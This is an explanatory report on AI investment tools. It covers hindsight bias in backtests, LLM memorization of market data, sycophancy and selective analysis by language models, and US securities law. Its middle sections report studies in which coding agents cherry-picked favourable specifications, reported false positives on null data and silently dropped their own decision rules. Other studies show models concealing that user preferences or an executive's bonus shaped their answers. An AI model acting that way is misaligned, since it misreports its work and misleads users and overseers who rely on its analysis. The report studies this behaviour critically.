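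Altiorem's *AI managed household portfolios*, a summary of the study, reports that the recommended companies had an average of 156,800 news articles each, compared with 16,500 for the average firm. Chip companies made up 40.9% of the portfolios. The stocks were expensive, with a book value (assets minus debts in the accounts) that averaged 24% of market value, compared with 71% across all firms. Portfolios from Google's Gemini held a median of only 4.5 stocks.

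The researchers began collecting recommendations in August 2025 and tracked how the stocks performed afterward, so hindsight could not affect the returns. Over six months the portfolios beat the S&P 500 by 1.7 percentage points. When the researchers compared each stock with others of similar size, valuation and recent momentum, the advantage fell to 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A five-year backtest of the same portfolios would probably look far better. Companies like Nvidia receive so much coverage partly because their share prices have soared. The model would pick these stocks because they are famous, and the backtest's returns would include the earlier gains that helped make them so.

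If many users receive the same recommendations, they may also crowd into the same stocks. CFA Institute (2026) cites research by Aghbabali, Chung and Huh, which found that investors increasingly traded in the same direction after ChatGPT's release. This doesn't seem inevitable with AI, at least for professionals. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) found that the returns of AI hedge funds moved together less than those of other hedge funds.

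Evidence from real customers is more encouraging. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, linked customers' trades to the questions they asked an assistant that a wealth management platform had built on ChatGPT and Gemini. Adopting the assistant increased investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. It also reduced the expected return that customers gave up through poor diversification by 0.43 points on average, and by 1.01 points for those with the least diversified portfolios.

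The two results are compatible because the requests differed. Carlin and colleagues asked for a stock portfolio that would beat the market, or for active management of one. Baldinger's investors also asked about allocation, retirement and taxes, which gave the assistant more chances to suggest an index fund. A tool that turns a theme into a list of stocks gets requests much more like Carlin's.

### When the model has seen the answers

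Language models learn from text that includes explanations of past price movements, such as articles on why Nvidia's shares soared in 2023. In a backtest that starts in January 2023, a model can therefore appear to predict a rise it has read about. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Michael Sury, who teaches finance at the University of Texas, describes a group in his class whose strategy "predicted" Nvidia's 2023 rise almost perfectly but failed when tested on dates after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends.

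In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five published trading agents on market periods from before and after October 2023, the training cutoff of the model they all used, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 stocks over two quarters in the middle of 2021 and over the last two quarters of 2024. Their total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second period, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower. A weaker market doesn't explain the drop, because the market rose by about 13.8% in the first period and 13.4% in the second.

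Two other tests support memory as the cause. The researchers put 2,000 questions about market history, such as Nvidia's closing price on 15 March 2022, to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3. Average scores ranged from 85% for prices to 93% for the effects of events. They also gave the trading agents altered data, with earnings reports removed or prices replaced by random ones. Between 69% and 82% of predictions stayed the same. A good analyst wouldn't reverse every decision because one input changed, but this is a high share for changes that large.

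The fall in returns is weaker evidence than it looks. A Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1.4, and the five agents' results aren't independent because they share a model and a pool of stocks. The comparison also doesn't include an ordinary trading rule written without a language model, and such a rule might have done worse in 2024 too.

Li and colleagues overstate when they write that returns collapse to "a statistical zero". In their own later test, from July 2024 to June 2025, one of the five agents, TradingAgents, earned more than buying and holding on all six assets. FinMem, whose returns had fallen the most, did worse than buying and holding on four of them. The evidence supports heavily discounting backtests of periods before the cutoff, but it doesn't show that these agents have no skill.

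### A remedy that makes the model write rules

*Profit Mirage* proposes a remedy called FactFin, in which the language model writes trading rules as code instead of choosing trades itself. FactFin first converts prices, company data and news into numerical inputs, then searches through variations of the rule for one that performs well. Finally, it alters the market data and penalizes rules whose decisions stay the same, since those decisions probably don't depend on the data.

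FactFin beat all nine rival systems in the test from July 2024 to June 2025. On average, its total return on each asset was 32% higher than the best rival's, in relative terms. But the test covered only one year, and the six assets were Apple, Nvidia, Tesla, BYD, Tencent and Bitcoin. All are famous and five rose over the year, so hindsight may have influenced the choice of assets too. FactFin can also overfit because it searches through many versions of each rule.

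The researchers also tested the parts of FactFin separately, which is more relevant to products like Composer. When the model only wrote code, 62% of its decisions on Apple and 67% of those on Tesla stayed the same after the data changed. With every step included, the figures were 31% and 34%. Fixed rules alone therefore don't remove hindsight. A model trained on data showing that technology stocks did well can write a rule that favours them, and the rule will look mechanical to the user.

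### Skill that survives the cutoff

Later research suggests that language models can extract real information from text as well as recall what they have memorized. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), a model forecast companies' capital spending from transcripts of their calls with investors. Before the cutoff, the forecasts were more accurate for companies and quarters that the model had probably memorized. After the cutoff, the researchers could no longer detect that advantage, but the forecasts still predicted spending (t = 3.44). However, other investors can read the same transcripts, so predicting a company's spending doesn't necessarily mean its shares are a good buy.

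The best evidence of a language model's skill at picking stocks comes from *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026). Starting in April 2025, Chen and Pu had a model search the web every trading day and score each of about 1,000 large American companies from −5 to 5. They collected the scores before the market opened, so the model could not have known the outcome. A portfolio of the 20 highest-ranked stocks, updated daily, gained about 50% over nine months, compared with 26% for the index. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.43, and they estimated that trading costs would take less than a tenth of the advantage.

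After adjusting for the market and for common styles of investing, such as buying recent winners, the advantage was 0.184% a day, or about 46% a year. Its t-statistic of 2.46 implies a 95% range of roughly 9% to 83% a year, so the study gives good evidence of some advantage but a very poor estimate of its size. The advantage shrinks quickly as the group of highly ranked stocks gets larger. If the researchers chose a cut-off of 20 after seeing the results, some of the advantage is luck.

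Carlin and colleagues also used live data, partly from the same months, and found no significant advantage. The model in Chen and Pu's study researched every company every night and replaced its portfolio each morning. A user who asks once for a chip portfolio and holds it for a year shouldn't expect the same result.

Chen and Pu's model also couldn't identify losers. Its lowest-ranked stocks did about as well as the market, perhaps because companies present bad news favorably and people on social media urge each other to buy after a price drop. If this is typical of language models, a tool has little basis for telling users that a stock they like will do badly. It has a much better basis for telling them that their backtest used hindsight, because it can compare the date it chose the stocks with the period the backtest covers.

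### Removing hindsight from the stock list

A tool can rebuild the list of companies as it stood at each simulated date, including companies that later failed. The Flybridge AI Index, a list of up to 20 companies, works somewhat like this. Flybridge chooses the companies once a year, and when one leaves the stock market, Flybridge removes it from the index but keeps its historical data. A rule such as "hold the ten chipmakers with the highest margins" is also fairly easy to test properly if the data include companies that no longer exist and show margins as first reported.

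Deciding which companies belonged to a theme in the past is harder. Anyone would now put Nvidia on a list of AI compute leaders, but in 2015 most people knew it for graphics chips used in video games. If a tool uses a language model to pick the companies that fitted the theme in 2015, training data from later years will probably influence the answer. Choosing stocks by theme can therefore introduce hindsight even when the test uses the right historical list of companies.

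Even an imperfect historical list would let a tool make a specific objection. In the invented example, the tool could report that three of the ten firms have failed since the start date and that including them cuts the annual return from 14.9% to 7.0%.

### Removing hindsight from the model

Testing only on dates after the training cutoff is the simplest way to exclude outcomes the model learned in training, but it leaves little data. A model whose training ended a year ago has a one-year test period, and the provider will probably replace it long before that period reaches five years. The newest models, which users are most likely to want, have the shortest test periods. An agent that can search the web must also be blocked from pages published after the date being tested, or it can look up what happened.

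Researchers can get longer test periods by training models on older text. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models, each trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from before a given year. Hindsight clearly made two of the three model families in the study look better at predicting. The third, ChronoGPT, predicted poorly in any case. The DatedGPT models learn from a small fraction of the text used to train commercial models, so testing a strategy on them is weak evidence about how ChatGPT or Claude would do with it.

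*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) proposes FinCAD, a correction for existing models. It estimates what the model remembers about a given company on a given date and penalizes that part of the answer, which requires extra computation for every token the model generates. Lower backtest returns alone don't show that the correction worked, because a penalty that made the model worse at everything would lower them too. The researchers therefore also measured the model's general reasoning and its performance after the cutoff.

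Another approach is to hide company names and dates. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a review of trading agents, describes work by Jeon and Lee that tests whether "blindfolded" models can still trade. But a model may still recognize a famous company from its figures, and hiding too much removes information an investor would have had. Masking is especially awkward for theme portfolios, since a model can't judge whether a company fits "Mars exploration" without knowing what the company does.

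Sury prefers to give the model a narrower job. Students in the class use language models to score the tone of old earnings calls, or to find contradictions in them, and then test separately whether the results predict returns. This reduces the influence of hindsight because the model doesn't have to predict which shares will rise. Sury acknowledges that some hindsight remains, since a model may rate an executive's answer as evasive partly because later articles called it that. The problem is probably worse for large companies, which get more coverage and which language models tend to recommend.

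### Waiting for live results

A portfolio's results after its creation can't benefit from hindsight in the choice of its stocks. Index providers already separate these results from earlier ones. For example, S&P Dow Jones Indices, in *S&P 500 Engle 6% VT TCA Index 2025 Performance*, labels everything from before the index's launch on 7 March 2025 as hypothetical. Public could do the same on its charts for everything from before the user created the portfolio. A new portfolio's whole chart would then correctly be labeled hypothetical.

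Live results accumulate slowly, though, and can have their own survivorship bias. People abandon strategies that lose money, so a platform that displays only active strategies will show a better record than its users achieved. A real advantage may also shrink over time. Chen, Sialm and Xu found that AI hedge funds outperformed other hedge funds in their early years, but that this lead declined, even among the earliest adopters.

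## How language models bend analysis towards what the user believes

A tool could count every revision and test each strategy on a historically accurate list of companies and still mislead its user, because a language model often chooses which tests to run and writes the summary of the results. Language models tend to favour the user's stated view over what the evidence supports, which is called sycophancy.

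Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) note in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that researchers use "sycophancy" for anything from agreeing with a false claim to withholding criticism. In an investment tool, it could take at least three forms. If a user believes that chip firms with high margins will beat the market, the model can agree and praise the idea. It can choose tests that favour the idea, perhaps by starting the backtest just after a crash or by comparing the portfolio with the S&P 500 instead of other chipmakers. Or it can run a fair test, find that margins made no difference, and still report that the results broadly support the thesis.

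Praise probably does the least harm, since most people have learned to discount it. Tests that favour the user's thesis are the hardest to notice because every number in the report can be correct. A user can catch a favourable verdict by checking it against the numbers, but many people use these tools to avoid studying the numbers.

### How training on approval can produce it

Developers usually fine-tune a language model on human judgements. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly. If people pick answers that agree with them slightly more often than they should, agreement raises the score and the language model learns to agree. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that assistants trained this way shifted their answers towards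 the user's beliefs. According to *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), they traced part of the problem to preference data that rewarded agreement over correctness.

The same process could also encourage one-sided analysis, though this is harder to show. Someone rating a report may not see the analyses the model discarded, and a clear finding is more satisfying to read than an inconclusive one. Raters also reward models for following instructions, and a user may instruct the model to "find evidence for my idea." A one-sided answer to that request is legitimate if the model makes clear that it is one-sided, rather than misleading the user by presenting it as a neutral test.

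Companies may have little commercial reason to train sycophancy out of their models. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) links it to greater dependence on the assistant. A company that measures how often its users return would see that dependence as success.

### Financial questions with known answers

Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, tested eight models on two sets of finance questions. FinanceBench asks for figures and reasoning based on company filings that come with the question. Finance Agent requires the model to find the information itself with tools. After each answer, the researchers either told the model it was wrong or proposed a different answer. In a separate test, they added information about the user's beliefs or past decisions that pointed away from the correct answer.

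The table gives the share of correct answers on FinanceBench.

| Model | No pressure | User says it is wrong | User proposes another answer | User's preferences added | Preferences filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.62 or 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
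| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

User preferences cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.83 to 0.24. Open disagreement mostly reduced accuracy less, and GPT-5.2 became more accurate when the user said its answer was wrong. But the researchers disputed every answer, right or wrong, so models could also correct their mistakes. The net change in accuracy therefore understates how often models abandoned a correct answer.

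Claude Sonnet 4.5 has two figures because the paper gives its accuracy with preferences as 0.62 in one table and 0.45 in two others. The table with 0.62 also lists 0.45 for the test in which the user proposed another answer, so the researchers may have swapped the two entries.

When the researchers added neutral information about the user, such as a liking for brief answers, accuracy stayed between 0.80 and 0.85, so the content of the preferences lowered accuracy, not just the extra text. But some of the drop isn't really sycophancy. In one sample, the user's team uses a simplified formula to calculate how long a company takes to pay its suppliers. An answer based on that formula would count as wrong on the benchmark, though the team might well consider it right. Another sample, closer to real pressure, describes an analyst who can approve or reject the software and has reported AI assistants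 for calculating a growth rate above 18%.

Models seldom disclosed that the preferences had influenced them. On FinanceBench, they acknowledged it in 23% to 49% of answers, and between 52% and 85% of their wrong answers contained no acknowledgement. Some models disclosed it even less often on Finance Agent when the preferences came through a memory tool instead of the user's message. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged the influence 2% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 never did. This setup is the most like Robinhood's product, where an agent reads the customer's positions and order history through tools, because a history of buying chip shares every month can also show what the customer would like to hear.

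These questions have known answers, such as what Amazon owed its suppliers. Most investment theses, such as the claim that the market has underpriced high margins, can't be looked up, so we can't assume accuracy would drop by the same amount in investment tools. A model should also give some weight to the views of a user who works in the chip industry, and it may be impossible to tell from a single answer whether it gave them too much. Sycophancy could be more common when no filing contradicts the user, or it could be less harmful because the user is more often right.

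### Stating a belief and asking for support

Mentioning a belief seems to influence an AI's analysis much less than asking for evidence to support it. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents a dataset, a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and left the rest of the analysis to them. The three hypotheses were that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, that AI assistance slows programmers down, and that people who watch more television news have policy views closer to their stated ideology. Four models carried out 4,946 runs under five sets of instructions, which were neutral, described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, or asked the agent to look for support with varying aggressiveness.

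A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results or estimates of the wrong quantity. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most aggressive instructions than under the sceptical ones, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for programming. Discarding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Calling a hypothesis plausible rather than implausible made a modest difference.

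*The Price of Agreement* found that preferences had a large effect, but it used preferences that a model had written specifically to sway the answer, often by supplying a wrong figure or method. Bertran and colleagues used instructions that conveyed only a general opinion, which may explain the apparent conflict. A user who mentions being optimistic about chips may therefore distort the analysis only a little, while a saved profile that specifies how growth "must" be calculated could distort it a lot.

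Most people who use a strategy builder are closer to asking for support than to stating an opinion. They ask for a strategy that beats the market, and when the backtest disappoints they ask for a better one. Each request may sound neutral, but together they amount to an instruction to keep looking until something works. (The statistics of searching through many versions, covered earlier, apply whether a person or a model does the searching.)

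Coding agents do resist some requests of this kind. Samuel Asher and five co-authors gave Claude Code and Codex four published political science datasets that showed little or no effect. Across 640 runs, they varied how hard the prompts pushed for a significant result. According to Balani and Panda's summary, the agents refused direct requests for significance as scientific misconduct and kept their estimates stable. But when a prompt made the same search sound respectable, the agents searched for favourable specifications. The results moved furthest from the truth where the research design left the most choices open. Backtests involve many such choices, including the dates, the cut-offs, the benchmark and how often to rebalance, so they may be especially vulnerable.

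The newest models still search for favourable results. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. An analysis chosen in advance would be significant about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of cases and GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%. Someone who ran independent tests and kept the best one would need about 15 tests to reach the first rate and 41 to reach the second. The user stated no belief, so the result is evidence of a willingness to find something, which isn't quite the same as sycophancy. It could have the same effect in a strategy builder, because the agent would find a strategy for a user who wants one.

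Behaviour also varied between models and tasks. When the researchers supplied data from a well-known minimum-wage study and asked for the most statistically compelling result, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the numbers looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same specification every time. On other data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search but still selected its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's assurance that it hasn't cherry-picked results therefore deserves little weight.

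### Similar estimates, different verdicts

An agent can also draw the opposite conclusion from much the same estimates. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had Claude Code and Codex test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question on which 73 human research teams had reached conflicting answers. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 10% of runs. When the prompt told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 90% of runs, although the distribution of its estimates barely changed.

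*AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, another version of the paper, reports 20 runs per agent under each prompt. Under the selection instruction, Claude Code's verdicts of support rose from 2 to 18, but the average share of its estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose only from 19% to 26%, a difference that could easily be chance. Codex's verdicts of support rose from 3 to 5. When the agents were told that they believed the hypothesis but were not asked to select anything, Claude Code gave 5 verdicts of support and Codex gave 4, also within the range of chance. With 20 runs per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect of belief, but not one as large as the instruction's effect on Claude Code.

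How much of this is sycophancy is debatable, since Claude Code was prompted for favourable results and supplied them. The verdicts can still mislead anyone who reads only the conclusion. An investor who asks for the strongest version of a thesis and then reads that the data support it may forget that the request shaped the answer.

The agent's plans show how the verdicts changed. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained an explicit rule for deciding whether the data supported the hypothesis, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. None of those 11 runs ended in support. When asked to select favourable results, Claude Code wrote such a rule in only 8 of 20 plans, and at least six of those eight runs still ended in support. Only 2 of the 20 conclusions under this prompt quoted a rule from the plan, compared with 10 under the neutral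 prompt. Claude Code rarely loosened its rules openly, and more often wrote none or didn't refer back to the one it had written.

### When the user states no view

A model may favour someone's interests even if that person has expressed no opinion. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut spending on projects such as research. One document showed that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. Cutting the research programme would save $75,000. In some trials the company was on course to beat the target by $40,000, and in others to miss it by $30,000, so the cut would secure the bonus. The researchers also changed two sentences to vary whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

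When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive cut an extra 8.1% of the budget on average, compared with 4.3% for models that reported to the auditor. Some extra caution about a shortfall is reasonable for any adviser, so the 3.8-point difference is the better measure of loyalty. That difference falls just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.065), but a follow-up provides stronger evidence. In the follow-up, the model always reported to the same executive, and the effect was 12.2 points when the bonus was that executive's own and 4.2 points when it was a colleague's. The models did this despite being told to be objective.

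The effect appeared in five of the eight models. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did not show it, and most of the eight are small or older models, so it is hard to know how common the behaviour is now. If it extends to investing, an agent that can see a customer has half their money in chip shares might be less critical of them even if the customer says nothing. In one trial, the model calculated in its reasoning that a cut would secure the bonus and noted that the bonus shouldn't drive the decision. It then recommended the cut to the executive without mentioning either point.

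### Conversations with real users

Sycophancy, at least in the form of excessive agreement, appears to be fairly uncommon in ordinary conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations from March and April in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back on Claude's answer and 9% when the user didn't. Personal finance made up 11% of the conversations, or about 4,100. Anthropic names only two subjects as exceptions to the generally low rate, spirituality at 38% and relationships at 25%, so the rate for finance was presumably nearer the average.

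The figure for pushback is a concern for a tool that raises objections, because users who care about a thesis will argue with an objection, and the model is most likely to withdraw it when they do. The comparison doesn't prove that pushback caused the agreement, since people may push back more in conversations that are already difficult. Still, a tool could guard against this fairly easily by keeping an objection on the screen until new evidence resolves it.

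Anthropic used the patterns it had found to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, then tested them by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and both new models were less sycophantic across all subjects. Anthropic says it can't attribute the improvement to this training in particular, since much else changes between models.

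But Opus 4.7 also ran Claude Code in the immigration study, where its verdicts of support rose from 2 to 18. Anthropic's classifier checks for behavior visible in the text of a conversation, such as undue praise and failure to hold a position. It wasn't designed to check whether a backtest starts on a convenient date or whether a verdict matches a table of estimates. A low rate of sycophancy in conversation is therefore weak evidence that a model's analysis is sound. Choosing a more capable model doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) argues that reliable analysis requires both the ability to use good methods and a separate ability to resist pressure towards a conclusion.

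None of these studies measured what users of a commercial strategy builder gained or lost. A biased analysis costs users money only if it persuades them to make a worse investment than they otherwise would have, and some would have bought the chip shares anyway. Baldinger's study of a wealth platform suggests that an assistant can improve customers' portfolios overall, even though it may sometimes have been sycophantic. The experiments give good reason to distrust a favourable report from an AI tool, but they don't show how much money users lose by believing one.

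### Filtering, auditing and other remedies

One remedy is to remove the user's opinion before the model does the analysis. Zhao and colleagues had another language model delete biased preferences from the input. Averaged over the eight models, this recovered nearly 60% of the accuracy lost on FinanceBench and about half of that lost on Finance Agent. They also tried labelling the preferences as unreliable, which raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.83 but did not help GPT-5-Nano. Labelling only works if someone already knows which information to distrust. Extra training on examples that contained misleading preferences raised a small model's accuracy from 0.36 to 0.38.

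Filtering is harder for an investment tool because the user's belief is also what the tool is asked to work on. A filter could remove the user's conviction but keep the thesis by turning "I'm sure high-margin chipmakers will keep winning, so build me something" into a request to test whether chipmakers with margins above 50% have beaten other chipmakers. It would also have to keep anything the user knows, such as that a supplier has just lost its largest customer, and it may struggle to tell this from opinion.

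An auditor checks the finished analysis. In the study by Bertran and colleagues, the auditor rejected 57% of runs under the most aggressive instructions and 23% under neutral ones, so it detected some of the bias. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts, and it may have shared some of their blind spots. But an auditor that examines one run at a time can't detect selection between runs. Two analyses can both be defensible and reach opposite conclusions, and a user who regenerates the report until it is favourable will end up with one that passes. Bertran and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the full range of results and the exact prompts. A strategy builder could run the same thesis under several neutral prompts and report how many runs supported it.

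Bias in the verdict seems easier to prevent. The tool can set the rule for a favourable verdict before the test and have ordinary software apply it, so that the language model explains the result but doesn't decide it. Claude Code's runs suggest that asking the model to write its own rule isn't enough. Even with a set rule, the model could still choose favourable dates or benchmarks, so those would have to be set in advance too.

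Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction for biased choices of analysis that doesn't require understanding how the agent searches. They rerun the agent from scratch on many subsets of the data, then divide how often it picks the same analysis when the result looks favourable by how often it picks that analysis overall. This ratio, λ, is 1 if the results don't influence the choice. By Bayes' rule, the chance of seeing a p-value of p or lower, given that the agent chose to report the analysis, is λ × p. If λ is 2.42, a reported p-value of 0.02 becomes about 0.05 after correction. In their simulations, the correction reduced the rate of false findings from the high rates above to nearly 5%.

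The method's drawback is that it requires running the agent many times for each answer. It also assumes that the user wrote the prompt without seeing any results. A user who has revised a strategy fourteen times in response to its backtests has already done part of the selection, and rerunning the agent can't reproduce that part. For these users, the correction would need to be used alongside a count of revisions.

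Telling the model to be harsh introduces a bias of its own. Balani and Panda gave a model summaries of statistical results and varied the instructions, collecting 480 responses. When they asked it to be brutally critical and look only for weaknesses, it wrongly cast doubt on a real, strong effect in 29 of 30 responses, compared with none when the request was neutral. The harsh prompt more or less required this, but so would a product's instruction to attack every thesis, and users would soon learn to ignore the objections.

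In one set of cases in that experiment, the summary showed an apparent effect that disappeared once the analysis accounted for the length of the responses. The model described this correctly in all 120 cases, whatever the prompt's instructions, including when it pushed for a positive reading. The model had been given the result of the decisive check. The experiment used only one model and one example of such a flaw, so this may not hold generally. But it suggests that a strategy builder should calculate the important checks itself, such as how the chip portfolio did against other chipmakers, and give the results to the model before it writes anything.

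## When the law requires a check on a strategy the user asked for

US securities law doesn't clearly require a firm to count revisions, rebuild old lists of companies or set the important tests in advance, though a firm could do these things because its customers would benefit. In some circumstances the law does require a check that an investment fits the customer, but a broker has that duty only when it makes a recommendation. Whether a broker must check a strategy that software built at the user's request therefore depends largely on whether the strategy counts as a recommendation.

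### What counts as a recommendation

The most useful guidance is NASD Regulation's *Notice to Members 01-23* (2001), which applied the suitability rule to online brokerage when people still disagreed about whether it belonged there. (NASD Regulation supervised American brokers until the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, FINRA, took over in 2007.) Under the notice, a communication is a recommendation if a customer would reasonably view it as a "call to action", or a suggestion to make a trade. The test is objective, so a firm can make a recommendation even if it intends only to inform. A research report that a customer requests may be mere information, but the same report with a note urging the customer to act on it may be a recommendation. The more closely a firm tailors a message about a security to one customer, the more likely the message is to be a recommendation.

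The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took the same approach when it adopted Regulation Best Interest in 2019, so the old examples still matter. The table matches some of them with features that an AI strategy builder has or could have.

| Example from 2001 | Recommendation? | Similar feature in an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| A screen for companies that meet broad, objective criteria, such as 25% earnings growth in one sector | No | Public's sample prompt for battery makers with revenue growth over 25% |
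| A search engine that ranks securities by criteria the customer selects | No | Sorting a library of strategies by past return |
| News alerts that the customer asked for | No | An agent's daily report on the user's holdings |
| A pop-up that encourages a particular customer to buy a security | Yes | "Your strategy would do better with this fund" |
| A tool that takes the customer's age, finances and risk tolerance, then lists securities to buy for a goal | Yes | A builder that asks about the user's life and returns a portfolio |
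| Software that studies a customer's activity and sends suggestions to buy or sell | Yes | An agent that reads past orders and proposes the next one |

The battery prompt is almost the same as the 2001 screen, but NASD Regulation put conditions on that example. The screen had to search a wide range of securities without favouring those the firm traded in or rated a buy, and it couldn't use subjective factors that the firm had developed. A language model may not meet the last condition, because it has to judge whether a company belongs under "Mars exploration", whereas anyone can check whether revenue grew by 25%.

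Carlin and colleagues found that language models also tend to pick companies with heavy press coverage. NASD Regulation seems to have worried mainly about brokers pushing shares they had an interest in selling, so a model's accidental preference for Nvidia may not matter legally. The notice did not set a clear legal boundary, and the state regulators' association, NASAA (2001), welcomed it while acknowledging that "there remains a lot of gray area".

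### What a broker owes the customer

Regulation Best Interest applies when a broker recommends a securities transaction or an investment strategy to a retail customer, roughly anyone investing for personal or household purposes. The broker must act in the customer's best interest at that moment and can't put its own interest first. It also has to disclose important facts, deal with conflicts of interest and maintain procedures for complying. But the duty of care is the one that bears most on a user's strategy, and it works like this:

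- The broker must understand the risks, rewards and costs well enough to believe that the recommendation could be in the best interest of at least some retail customers.
- It must have a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation is in this customer's best interest, given facts such as their age, other investments, finances, goals, time horizon, need for cash and tolerance for risk.
- If it recommends a series of trades, the series must not be excessive, even if each trade looks fine by itself.

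FINRA Rule 2111, the suitability rule, has much the same structure but requires only that a recommendation be suitable. Since 2020 it hasn't applied where Regulation Best Interest does, so it matters mostly for institutions and businesses. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 12-25* (2012), which is still helpful guidance on the rule, explains that a broker must use reasonable diligence to understand a recommended strategy, including its "potential risks and rewards", and then decide whether it suits at least some investors.

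This is about as close as these rules come to requiring a check on the evidence. If a broker recommends a strategy because of its backtest, and the broker's own records show that the backtest is the best of 2,000, the broker arguably hasn't understood the potential rewards. But the standard is easy to meet, because a portfolio of chip shares surely suits some investors even if its backtest is flawed.

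The rest of the duty of care is mostly about whether an investment suits the user's circumstances. Suppose a 35-year-old with a secure job outside the chip industry, a year's expenses in cash and a diversified pension puts 3% of their savings into high-margin chip firms. That investment could easily be suitable even if the thesis is false and the market has priced those margins perfectly. A tool could satisfy a suitability rule by asking whether the user needs the money for a house deposit, without ever mentioning that the backtest covers only three years.

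A broker that recommends nothing has none of these duties. NASD Regulation confirmed that a firm that only carries out a customer's trade doesn't have to analyse suitability, though it may. The firm must still collect basic financial information, largely to protect itself and the markets from customers who can't pay.

### What an adviser owes the client

Investment advisers have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty, under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. It applies to the whole relationship, including how the adviser manages the account afterwards. In a 2019 interpretation, the SEC explained that an adviser needs a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives and must give advice in the client's best interest. Adviser and client can agree to a narrower service if the adviser discloses this fully and the client gives informed consent, but the client can't waive the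 duty altogether. (Hedge clauses, which try to limit the adviser's liability, are a matter for the next section.)

The SEC's staff issued guidance in 2017 on robo-advisers, which manage portfolios by software. Some of these services let clients pick a different portfolio from the recommended one. The staff suggested that the services explain why another portfolio might be more appropriate, and consider pop-up boxes that alert clients when their choice conflicts with their stated objectives. So American regulators have at least once encouraged investment services to challenge a client's choice, though these were only suggestions and concerned whether the portfolio suited the client.

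### Coding, choosing and improving

The legal position changes as a tool makes more of the investment decisions. Suppose a user writes, "Hold TQQQ when it closes above its 200-day average and Treasury bills when it doesn't," and the tool turns this into code. The user has chosen both investments and the condition for switching between them, so the tool does little more than take an order. A broker almost certainly has no duty to check the strategy, even if the user plans to put their retirement savings into a fund that triples the market's daily moves.

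The legal position becomes less certain with each detail the user leaves the tool to decide. If the user asks for "a leveraged technology fund" and the tool chooses TQQQ, the tool has selected a security. Choosing a 200-day period over a 150-day one seems more like choosing a setting than suggesting a trade, although it could easily affect the user's returns more than the choice between two similar funds.

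A tool that proposes stocks for the user's theme is harder to classify. It can resemble a screen, since the user supplies the idea and the tool searches for matches. SoFi describes Composer's process as depending on "parameters and selections [users] control", which fits the 2001 examples of tools that customers direct themselves. But NASD Regulation warned that several steps can together amount to a recommendation even if none does alone. Its example was a tool that suggests changing the customer's mix of investments and then lists securities for doing so.

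A theme builder interprets the idea, lists the shares, shows them beating the S&P 500 and offers to buy them for the user. Public also gives each index a "unique asset score" for its historical returns, stability and diversification. A high score next to an offer to invest could reasonably influence a customer to trade, which is one of the factors in the notice, even though the score doesn't steer the search. The best counterargument is that nobody told the user to invest in the theme. Most theme builders fall somewhere between a plain screen, which is probably outside the definition, and a tool that picks shares based on the user's age and finances, which is probably inside it.

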